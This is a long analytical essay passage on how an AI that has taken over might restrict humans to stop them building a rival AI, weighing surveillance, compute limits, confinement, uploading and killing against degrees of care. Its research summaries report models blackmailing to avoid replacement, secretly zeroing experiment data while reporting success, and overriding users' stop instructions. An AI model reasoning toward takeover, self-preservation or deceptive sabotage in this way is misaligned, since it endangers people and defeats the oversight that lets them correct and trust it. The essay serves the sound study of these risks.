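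In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and got 20 answers. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that it is physically possible and, assuming it is, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause it. The second average seems to contain an error, since five of the 20 answers were 90 percent or higher, and these alone would bring it to at least 22.5 percent. Almost no one gave an answer near that average, and eleven respondents answered zero. Several of those eleven argued that the hot early universe would already have set off any decay that could be set off. Most of the high answers rested on the principle that a determined civilisation can eventually do anything physics permits.

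Multiplying the averages gives roughly a one-in-ten chance that technology could cause vacuum decay. This uncertainty is about what physics allows, so it doesn't recur every year. An AI with the same beliefs would put the total risk from this attack at no more than about 10 percent, however long it planned to live, and better physics might lower that figure to zero. If technology turned out to be able to cause vacuum decay, the AI would face a hazard that no lead could remove.

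Even then, people might lack the means. In the follow-up, Stone guesses that triggering vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star, and the survey's respondents mentioned particle accelerators as wide as the Sun. Humans could not build such a machine with one planet's energy, but they might if they had a whole galaxy. More settlements would also raise the risk. Stone quotes Ord's observation that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of causing vacuum decay, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would be nearly 10 percent a year.

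Distance would eventually limit the damage. A commenter under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* notes that in 100 to 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut off the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own, from the rest of the universe. After that, even vacuum decay starting here could not reach AIs that had settled elsewhere. *The goal of longtermism*, another forum post, makes the stronger claim that a civilisation able to harvest 0.03 percent of the Sun's power could make its risk of extinction fall exponentially for ever, even if vacuum decay is possible. For an incumbent that had spread far enough, a constant risk of one in a trillion a year would add up to at most about 14 percent before the Local Group was cut off. Over the remaining 10³⁶ years, only the Local Group would be at risk. This holds only if humans stay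 in the Local Group. If they had settled other clusters too, the AIs there would still face the same risk from the humans near them.

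## What it would take to stop humans building AI

An incumbent with a large enough lead could let humans try to build a rival. One that doesn't trust its lead can make such attempts rarer or less likely to succeed. An incumbent's options, from mildest to harshest, are to tolerate human AI research and rely on its own strength, to build controls into computers, to watch everyone constantly, to limit human technology, to confine people or upload them, and to kill them. Computer controls and technology limits are forms of *capability denial*, keeping humans from the chips, knowledge or tools they would need to build powerful AI.

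### Tolerance, and controls inside computers

People would lose nothing under open tolerance. The incumbent would have to protect everything it owned against whatever they might build, and Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart for materials would probably be easier. But the incumbent might need most of this protection anyway. If it kept building better versions of itself, a version that went wrong would be more dangerous than any human project. Even with this protection, the incumbent would still be exposed to a human-built rival that found an easily made weapon the incumbent had overlooked.

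A slightly stricter incumbent could let people own computers but make it impossible to train a powerful AI on them. A reader discussing Cotra's post suggested putting controls in all computers and robots. After a takeover the incumbent would own the chip factories, so it could build these controls into every new chip with almost no extra effort. Most people would hardly notice, but programmers could no longer run anything they liked, and AI researchers could no longer work in their field.

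People could get around the controls by using old chips, which have none, or by finding a flaw in the new chips. Either way, they would have little computing power, at least at first. So the controls work best if training a dangerous AI takes a lot of computing power, but the amount needed for any given ability has been falling quickly.

### The falling need for computing

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.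 He thinks computing power alone is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. It first combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, for each model. Among models that share a training method, C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is how good the method is. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

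At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years. If sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about 200 years to do 10²⁶ operations, two years to do 10²⁴ and a week to do 10²².

Other estimates imply slower progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by half every 16 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold yearly fall, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Cheaper computing would matter less after a takeover, because the incumbent would decide which chips people could buy.

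| Estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁶ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 8.9 years | 17.7 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, highest estimate | 50-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

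Kaplan's figure alarmed people who hope to control AI by monitoring large data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) feared that computing clusters too small to monitor would soon be dangerous, or already were. Nesov replied that the strongest models may take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. He reasoned that if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶, and newer methods need only a third as many, somebody would still need 10²⁶ to match it.

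The trend can't continue indefinitely, because after a little over 33 years of sixfold improvement a year, training one of today's models would take a single multiplication. Training must require some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum for human-level intelligence is probably far below what a data centre provides.

The rate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, largely because the three Llama families give different values of k. They assume, without enough data to check, that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many techniques help large runs much more. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a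 factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations but fourfold at 10²⁵. He thinks this probably has little effect on whether AI research could rapidly speed itself up without more chips. It could have a large effect on a hidden project, whose members might know all of the industry's best techniques but get only part of the benefit because their training runs are small.

Past improvements came from an industry with many researchers and enough chips to test their ideas. People under an incumbent AI would have few chips, and the incumbent might closely watch those who knew how to use them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that computing power doesn't produce a powerful model without talented researchers. A hidden model as good as one from 2026 would be far from threatening a superintelligence, although it could help its makers design a better model.

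### A human plan for a ban

The most relevant plan for governments to stop the development of superintelligence comes from researchers at Soares's institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a group of countries led by the United States and China. They want it to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An incumbent AI would have other reasons for a ban and might want it to last forever, but it would face many of the same practical problems.

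The treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have ruled it out. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

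These limits would directly affect few people, but enforcing them would take a lot of investigation. Governments would look for existing chips by tracing sales, checking electricity use, making surprise inspections and encouraging informers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips they found. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because a hidden stock is dangerous no matter how many other chips exist.

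The treaty would also ban some AI research. Without that ban, they argue, the amount of computing that governments have to watch for would fall by about two-thirds every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. A sudden advance could be worse because it might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Governments would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and might ban work on other approaches to AI that began to look promising.

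Most people would probably notice such a treaty about as much as they notice controls on nuclear technology, as long as the research ban held. If the ban failed, governments would have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong. An incumbent AI planning for billions of years could hardly assume that nobody would ever make progress in secret, so it would need to be ready to control small computers as well as large ones.

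The treaty also depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues warn that after that point governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures. An incumbent would start from this harder position, because somebody would already have trained a dangerous AI. People might have kept copies of earlier models, and a model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive. Searching the world for hard drives would intrude on people's homes much more than searching for data centres.

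A superintelligent enforcer could restrict AI development more precisely than governments could. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous. A superintelligence might know, and it could tell from reading a program whether the program was forecasting the weather or training a rival. It could then leave almost all computing and most research alone. Precision would help people less if a laptop were enough to build a dangerous AI, because even a precise enforcer would then have to control laptops.

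### Police for every person

Constant observation would let an incumbent catch people who built their own computers, and could also protect it from weapons that don't involve AI. Observation would be particularly useful against vacuum decay, if that is possible, because no defence works once the decay has started.

The commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* who proposed several AI police for every human thought they would not use much energy compared with people's own bodies. They could also look after the humans' habitat and run its machinery, which somebody would have to do anyway. The commenter saw them as a few more copies of the impregnable AI and robots that the AIs would use everywhere else. In the version under Cotra's post, the police would watch everything people did and could physically stop any of it, but people could otherwise live with great wealth and advanced technology.

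The claim about energy use is plausible. Five police minds as efficient as a human brain would together use about as much power as the body of the person they watched. Today's chips are much less efficient. A single H100 can draw 700 watts, and a superintelligent mind might need far more power than a brain. But even if the police used a thousand times as much energy as people's bodies, the total would be about half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. By Drescher's estimate, that much waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.3 degrees Celsius, and an incumbent could avoid most of the warming by running the police minds in space. However, efficiency would also make a rival easier to hide, since a mind that used only 20 watts would give off very little heat for the police to notice.

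People would lose nearly all their privacy. The police would have to watch more than laboratories, because people could pass on a method for building AI in conversation. Whether an incumbent AI would regret this depends on what it wants for humans.

The police might still miss what people were thinking, so someone as gifted as Ramanujan could secretly work out how to program a powerful AI. But nobody could train a modern model in their head. If all 8 billion people did one calculation every second for 80 years, they would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 500 times too few to reach 10²². The inventor would need a machine and probably help, both of which the police could look for. Scher and colleagues think that approaches outside today's methods would probably need much less computing, which would make the worry more serious. The police could respond by scanning people's brains as well, but then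 even their thoughts would not be private.

Police for 8 billion people would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. To keep the hazard rate at one in a trillion a year, the average person's chance of getting a damaging rival past them would have to be about one in 10²² a year. That is more achievable than it sounds, because most people would never try and most rivals would be harmless to an incumbent with a large lead. A flaw shared by all the police would be more worrying than a single careless officer, because if they were copies of the same system, somebody who found a way to fool one could fool the rest.

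### Ceilings, confinement and uploading

An incumbent that did not trust its police could limit the technology people have. If it held them to the level of 1976, they would still have jet aircraft, antibiotics and television. The leading supercomputer of that year, the Cray-1, would have needed about two million years to do 10²² operations, at its maximum of 160 million a second. The incumbent could also give people newer medicines and machines that they could not turn into computers.

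This would make the police's work easier, because chip factories are large and depend on many specialised suppliers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments shut down existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to train a superintelligence. An incumbent with ten years' warning should have little trouble stopping the attempt. People would lose most of the computers they now use and any prospect of advancing their technology beyond the ceiling. They might still build a rival by linking huge numbers of crude machines, or without chips, for example by growing brain tissue.

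Confinement limits how much matter and energy people can collect. If the incumbent kept them in the solar system, they could live freely there but would never have the resources of a galaxy. That would protect distant AIs from anything slower or weaker than vacuum decay, but people on Earth could still build a rival that attacked whatever was nearby. A small, sealed habitat would be safer for the incumbent but worse for the people in it. Either kind of confinement would use almost none of the incumbent's resources and would leave it the stars that humans might otherwise have settled.

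Uploading people would give an incumbent much more control over them. People who lived as software on its computers would have no physical access to chips and only as much computing power as it allowed them. Secretly training a rival would take far more computing power than a mind normally needs, and the incumbent would be supplying it. The incumbent could also store people without running them until its lead was larger, and they could build nothing in the meantime. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources, perhaps less.

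Uploaded people would lose their bodies and any protection from an incumbent that could read, pause or edit their minds. If the incumbent uploaded people who had not agreed and would not agree on reflection, Greenblatt would count that as killing them. Uploading would also create a new danger for the incumbent, because an upload that found a flaw in the software and escaped could run faster copies of itself and might become something very like a rival AI.

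### Killing compared with watching

Killing everyone would stop humans from building a rival AI. Hidden models that were already running could still cause trouble, but nobody would be left to improve them or start new ones. Soares thinks killing everyone would be much easier than monitoring people, and he asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists alive.

The commenter who proposed the AI police was mainly answering a different question. Having enough energy to run several police per person does not ensure that they would catch everyone, and by calling them impregnable the commenter assumed much of what Soares doubts. Still, the police would have advantages that human prison guards lack. Prisoners sometimes escape, but their guards are no more intelligent than the prisoners and usually have many people to watch. The AI police would be far more intelligent than the people they watched and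 would outnumber them. They would probably stop nearly every attempt to build a rival AI, though an incumbent AI with a very long future might still worry about the attempts they missed.

Even if Soares is right that killing is easier, it matters how much easier. He was discussing an AI indifferent to humans, which would have no reason to accept even a slightly more troublesome alternative. An AI that cared about humans at all would count their deaths as a loss. It would kill them only if, under each of the other restrictions, it expected to lose more by keeping them alive, counting the remaining risk of a rival.

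Killing people could also be difficult and dangerous for an incumbent that still depended on human power stations and factories, especially if people fought back. But monitoring them would also be hardest then, because the incumbent would have few police and people would still have data centres and a great many chips. Later, with factories in space and enough police to watch everyone, it could keep monitoring people using very few of its resources. An incumbent that cared slightly about humans would then have much less to gain by killing them, so the most dangerous time for humans would be before it had built those factories and police.

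## What it means for an AI to care about humans

Whether an incumbent AI that spared humans would also leave them free depends on what it cares about. It might value people's survival, their welfare, their getting what they want, or their freedom from coercion. People who care about each other usually value all four, but an AI could value one without the others. Which of these it valued would greatly affect how it treated people who might build a rival AI.

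### A town that secretly builds computers

Suppose the incumbent AI has limited how much computing power people may own, and a town of 20,000 is secretly building more than the limit allows. Most residents want it for games or medical research, but a few hope to train a powerful AI. The incumbent estimates a one-in-a-million chance that they will succeed and that their AI will kill everyone on Earth.

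If the incumbent cares only about the survival of the human species, it could kill the whole town, because billions of people would remain. If it cares about each person's survival, it would count every resident's death as a loss, but it could still confine the residents, keep them permanently asleep, or store them as uploads if it regarded uploads as survivors. Neither kind of care gives it a reason to let them keep the computers.

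An AI that cares about welfare wants people's lives to go well. It would avoid making people miserable, but to stop them building a rival AI it might move them somewhere pleasant that had no workshops, or alter their brains so that they would rather garden than build computers. It would see nothing wrong with altering them if it thinks a good life consists of pleasure, but if it thinks a good life includes making one's own decisions, it would count the alteration as a harm, though perhaps one worth doing.

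Caring about human welfare can also give an AI a reason to restrict people, because a rival AI might harm humans as well as harming the incumbent. The incumbent's own makers lost control of it, and a hidden group with few chips would be less able to test its work than they were. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Confiscating the computers would do that much harm only if it were as bad for each resident as losing 40 percent of their life. So an AI that cared about welfare would probably confiscate them even if no rival could hurt the AI itself, unless it was confident that it could protect people from any rival that appeared.

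By the same arithmetic, taking computers away from all 8 billion people to prevent this one danger would do more harm than good if each person lost the equivalent of more than about 40 minutes of an 80-year life. An AI that cared about welfare would therefore have reason to restrict only dangerous groups.

An AI that cares about people getting what they want has to decide whose wishes count. The residents want their computers, but the rest of humanity might want the incumbent to stop them, and would outnumber them by 400,000 to one. The AI could also offer substitutes. Residents who want computers to help cure a disease might accept a cure instead, but those who want a machine outside the incumbent's control would not accept one it controls. And if the AI only wants people's wishes to come true, it could replace the wish for computers with one that is easier to grant. It could not do this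 if it cared about the wishes people already have.

An AI that cares about non-coercion would object to raiding the town, threatening the residents or locking them up. It could still pay them to stop, argue with them honestly, strengthen its own defences or refuse to sell them chips. Refusing to sell chips is capability denial without force, but if the incumbent owned every chip factory on Earth, the residents might see little difference between the refusal and force. Concern for people's own choices is the only kind of care that counts directly against restriction. The other kinds count against restriction only when it kills people, makes their lives worse or frustrates more wishes than it fulfils.

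### When a choice is still one's own

A superintelligence might not need force to get the computers. If it could predict exactly which words would persuade each resident, it could talk the whole town into handing the computers over. It is unclear whether that would respect the residents' choice or bypass it.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a test for whether a decision is legitimately a person's own. The test covers all the ways the person's life could go, except those in which something rewrites their brain or a superhumanly skilled swindler takes over their thinking. What the person decides in the remaining histories, taken together, counts as their own decision. The essay argues that such decisions are still the person's own if a superintelligence knows them or carries them out, but not if it helps too much in making them. By this test, the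 incumbent would have to ask whether the residents would have given up their computers if it had never spoken to them.

But the test protects people's decisions better than it protects the towns they might live in. The essay allows that an AI might work out what people would decide entirely in its imagination, and that those people might exist only there unless they decided to ask for another existence. An incumbent AI could then honour the residents' decisions about their lives without any physical town, workshop or chip that could threaten it. A commenter under the essay had a more ordinary worry, that people would leave so much to the AI that they never developed the skills to decide things for themselves.

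A definition of free choice would also have to withstand an AI looking for loopholes. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* seeks definitions of manipulation and respect for preferences that would do so, and would still work after the AI's basic picture of the world had changed. People's ordinary idea of manipulation, for example, depends partly on their intuitions about free will, and an AI that decided those intuitions were mistaken might conclude that there was no free choice to respect. Care for survival is easier to define, so it might also be easier to give to an AI, which would be bad for the town.

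### The argument about kindness

Christiano and Soares argued in 2023 about whether an AI would care at all about what people want. Soares had argued in a post that cosmopolitan values don't come free, meaning nobody should expect an AI to value other minds' flourishing by default. In the comments, Christiano accepted that general point but objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

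Christiano argued that people care a little about what weak agents want, even agents with no power over them. Some people, for example, care whether cows get what they want, not just whether there are pleasant-looking cows in the fields. He called this kindness and measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity would use much more than a millionth. As he understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 percent confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth, even though humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine.

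He also had a reason to expect other minds to be slightly kind. A mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and a preference that uses a trillionth of the mind's resources is too small for evolution or training to remove. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave kindly. A single example of a kind species can't justify much confidence about AIs, but it makes it hard to defend near-certainty that they will be unkind.

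This sort of kindness might still not help the town. Christiano said that people kill cows because it helps them achieve something else, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily insignificant reason, but preventing a rival AI would be a significant one. People who care about cows also keep them behind fences, and few would take down a fence because a cow wanted to leave.

Soares agreed that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought there were too many wrong ways to do it. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. He also asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He renamed this concern for people's preferences *pseudokindness* because "kindness" suggested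 too much.

Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. An agent can have a real preference for giving others what they want and still never act on it, if it always has a similar option it likes better.

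Christiano replied that when people try to help someone who hates the help, they normally try something else. He thought an AI would only have to avoid doing things to humans that they considered as bad as death, and would not need to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. He also thought that ordinary attempts to respect others' preferences often include respect for their autonomy. This is a good answer to the fear that a kind AI would kill people by mistake. It is less reassuring about an AI taking people's computers, because most people would not consider losing a computer as bad as death.

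Another commenter pointed out that an AI unsure how to help could leave people alone. A further suggestion was that the first approximation to pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed computation and let it run indefinitely. People in such a world could do what they liked, including destroying themselves with an AI of their own, but they could not affect anything outside it. This form of kindness might suit an incumbent AI well, because it could let people build a rival and still be safe, provided that nothing could get out of the closed world.

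The exchange changed Soares's view somewhat. He came to think there might be at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans alive and warp them in a direction it preferred. He also mentioned an AI that confined humanity and gave people more power than they were wise enough to use. Humans survive in both futures, but the AI does not leave them free.

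Even real kindness might not last. One participant expected an AI's idea of kindness to break down as the AI became more intelligent, and compared this to people who stop trying to please sky gods because they no longer think the concept describes anything, rather than because they have become harsher. An AI might similarly lose interest in existing humans and prefer to be kind to idealised ones it could create. Another commenter answered that an AI with some kindness would steer its own development towards something it could still recognise as kind. That is plausible if the AI can foresee how its values will change, but less so if they drift.

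In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. He says that things would then keep some autonomy because they already exist, even if they are not the best things the AI could create. This would give the incumbent a reason to leave the town alone. But an AI that gave up special concern for existing beings would lose that reason. Nesov argues that the aim is possible, but does not estimate how likely an AI is to have it.

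### Slight care that goes wrong

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI comes to want people to be free and to have their wishes met, along with millions of other things. They expect its other preferences to distort this one. Many people who want to preserve nature would gladly remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change humans too.

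They then give examples, not predictions, of what slight care might turn into. The AI might grant every wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might separate people so they couldn't kill each other, then let most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes. It might fulfil cruel wishes as readily as loving ones. It might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or allow people to change but push the changes towards its own strange tastes. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them to themselves, so that the first person to master the simulation could rule the others until the stars died out.

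Some of these AIs would stop the town from building a rival AI even if they never thought about that risk. People the AI had separated could not work together on a secret project, and digitised people would have only the computing power it gave them. But somebody might ask the AI that grants every wish for a rival AI. It would have to refuse if it wanted to stay in power, so even the most permissive AI on the list would probably impose this one restriction.

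Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against thinking of partial values as a complete set of human values, each given little weight. An AI that had every human value except the love of novelty might make people repeat the same best day forever. By the same reasoning, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of coercion could give the town health, wealth and long life, and take away its computers without regret.

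The examples show many ways slight care could go wrong, but not how likely each one is. Christiano's reply to Soares applies to several of the examples, because the victims would object and an AI that cared about their wishes would probably notice. But objections would make no difference to an AI that cared only about keeping people alive, and little difference to one that cared about their welfare but was sure it understood their welfare better than they did.

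### A kind master

An incumbent that decided to leave the town alone could still change its mind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that this is enough to make people unfree. He takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit's republicanism. On that account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. An agent with this capacity dominates others even if it never uses it, just as a kind owner still dominates a pet.

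Sparrow's argument exposes a weakness in Nesov's comparison between life under a superintelligence and life under the laws of physics. Physical laws determine everything the residents do, but unlike the superintelligence, they cannot choose to confiscate the residents' computers.

Sparrow holds that power is compatible with people's freedom only if they can contest how it is used and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Humans under an incumbent AI could hardly do either without something like a rival AI. So an incumbent that valued freedom in this sense would want people to be able to threaten it, and would see some remaining risk to itself as part of its goal. Slight care seems unlikely to go that far. An overwhelming lead would let the incumbent tolerate any computers the town built, but only because the residents could never use them to resist it, so they still wouldn't be free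 in Sparrow's sense.

Sparrow considers an AI designed to be unable to want anything against human interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and fears that its fixed idea of human interests might differ from people's own. He allows that people might be right to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. He is convincing about what the residents would lack, but they would still have good reason to prefer a master that left them alone to one that raided their homes.

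### Weights and rules

*Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay named after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, distinguishes what an agent does with spare matter and energy from how it treats agents with different values. An AI could be generous with its resources and still treat people badly, for example by giving humanity a galaxy but sending police to every town in it.

An AI's concern about how it treats people could be a weight or a rule. Partial care, as defined earlier, is a weight. The AI counts harm to people as a loss, but accepts the harm if it would otherwise lose more. An AI that gave some weight to the residents' freedom would raid the town once the danger seemed great enough. A rule forbids certain acts no matter what the AI would gain. An AI with a rule against raiding people's homes would not raid the town even if it expected the residents' AI to destroy it,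 though it would try every other way of protecting itself.

An AI might be almost indifferent to humans and still have a rule against ever using force on them. Most people, likewise, would not murder a neighbour for his house, even if they had no affection for him and were certain to get away with it. If an AI had such a rule, how much it cared about humans would be a poor guide to how it treated them.

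How much a rule protected people would depend on its wording. A rule against killing would still allow the incumbent AI to imprison the residents for life. A rule against force might allow it to stop delivering food that the town depended on. If the AI wanted to minimize coercion in the world, it might raid one town to prevent a rival from coercing everybody, because it would weigh the coercion in the raid against the coercion it prevented. Only a rule against the AI itself coercing people would rule out the raid. Many human rules also have exceptions for emergencies, and an exception for threats to the AI's existence would remove the rule's protection when the residents most needed it.

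A capable AI could have rules of this kind, since people can make elaborate plans and still respect norms. One objection is that AIs without rules would defeat AIs with them, because they would have more options. That matters less to an incumbent that has already won. But the town might be building an AI without rules, and an incumbent whose rules prevented it from interfering would need a lead large enough to survive that rival.

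### What current models do

Researchers have tested whether current AI models will harm people to protect themselves or their goals. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models worked as agents in invented situations. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that people planned to replace it and could prevent this by blackmailing an executive. Other scenarios gave models the opportunity to commit corporate espionage or murder. Models from companies across the industry sometimes took the harmful action.

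In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across test scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

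These results are encouraging about training, but they also show that a good score on one test can mean little. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though a firmly held value should not depend on the model's name.

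Later models may also recognise the well-known blackmail and espionage scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated these tests and found no harmful actions in any of 16 test conditions. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether a model weighs harm against its goals, in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which a model could protect its goal only by doing the harm, and tested Qwen2.5-32B, an older Chinese system. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, to score how important it considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm. Adding the effects of the two scores predicted 56 percent of the variation in its choices on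 conflicts left out of the calculation. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important or the harm was less severe.

A weight would produce this pattern. A rule against a whole category of harm, such as coercion, should have made the model unusually reluctant to do anything in that category. But when Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for such categories, the prediction improved only to 59 percent. It improved to 81 percent when they let every goal and every harm have its own effect, so the model may still have been very reluctant to perform particular acts.

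The model's behaviour also depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45 percent of runs when the prompt stated that nothing else would save its goal. When it had to work this out from the messages, the rate fell to 3 percent. This drop doesn't show that the model behaved much better. In 84 percent of those runs it neither did the harm nor refused to, mostly because it failed to reach the decision.

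In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put 11 models in a survival game where they could use permitted resources, cooperate, or tap a forbidden resource that humans depended on. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce, as an AI would if it weighed human welfare against its other goals. The ethical models might have followed a rule against harming humans, or they might have given human welfare enough weight that nothing in the game outweighed it.

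Newer models sometimes override people for reasons that look more like concern for others than self-preservation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI. Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run, then admitted this when a colleague questioned it directly. Models from several other companies also interfered in some runs, but usually told the team. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found signs that its user was defrauding investors. In one run it used his laptop to warn them after he had told it to stop taking actions, but in others it helped him hide the evidence.

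Lynch and colleagues also showed models another AI that had plainly refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had obeyed them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74 percent of the time when the prompt said a correct answer would help train future models not to refuse, but only 3 percent of the time when a correct answer would have no such effect and a wrong one would discourage refusal. An incumbent that behaved similarly might override the town to protect everyone it thought the town endangered. However, the researchers deliberately searched for situations that would make models misbehave, so their rates do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

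Tests of respect for human autonomy are gentler. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 simulated requests to measure how well 25 models supported people's control over their own lives. Some requests tested whether a model would leave an important decision to the user, and others whether it would accept an eccentric value, such as a love of palindromes, that led the user to give up money. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most in general but were the worst at leaving users' values alone.

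Sturgeon and colleagues chose harmless eccentricities so that the models' safety training would not affect the results. That makes the benchmark a cleaner measure of respect for autonomy, but it leaves out the conflict in the town, where respecting some people's choices might endanger others. A closer test would give the user a project that is probably harmless but has a small chance of disaster, and record whether the model helps, warns, refuses or interferes as that chance grows.

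Even a model that did well on such a test might behave differently as an incumbent. In most of these experiments the prompt supplies the model's goal and situation, so the results reflect how the model plays a role as well as what it wants. Models may also suspect that they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. And people can retrain or switch off every model tested so far, which gives even an AI that doesn't care about humans at all a reason to behave well. An incumbent would no longer have that reason, and it might have spent years revising its values since anyone last tested them.

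## Weighing slight care against the risk of a rival

An incumbent AI that cares about people's freedom may still take it away if it expects to lose more by leaving them free. A short formula can illustrate this comparison, though most of its numbers are invented. The formula applies only if the AI weighs people's freedom against its other goals, which an AI with a strict rule against coercion would not do.

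Suppose an incumbent can choose among restrictions, from leaving people entirely free to killing them all. It measures every loss as a share of everything it values apart from humans, and picks the restriction with the lowest value of

spending + q·L + w·H

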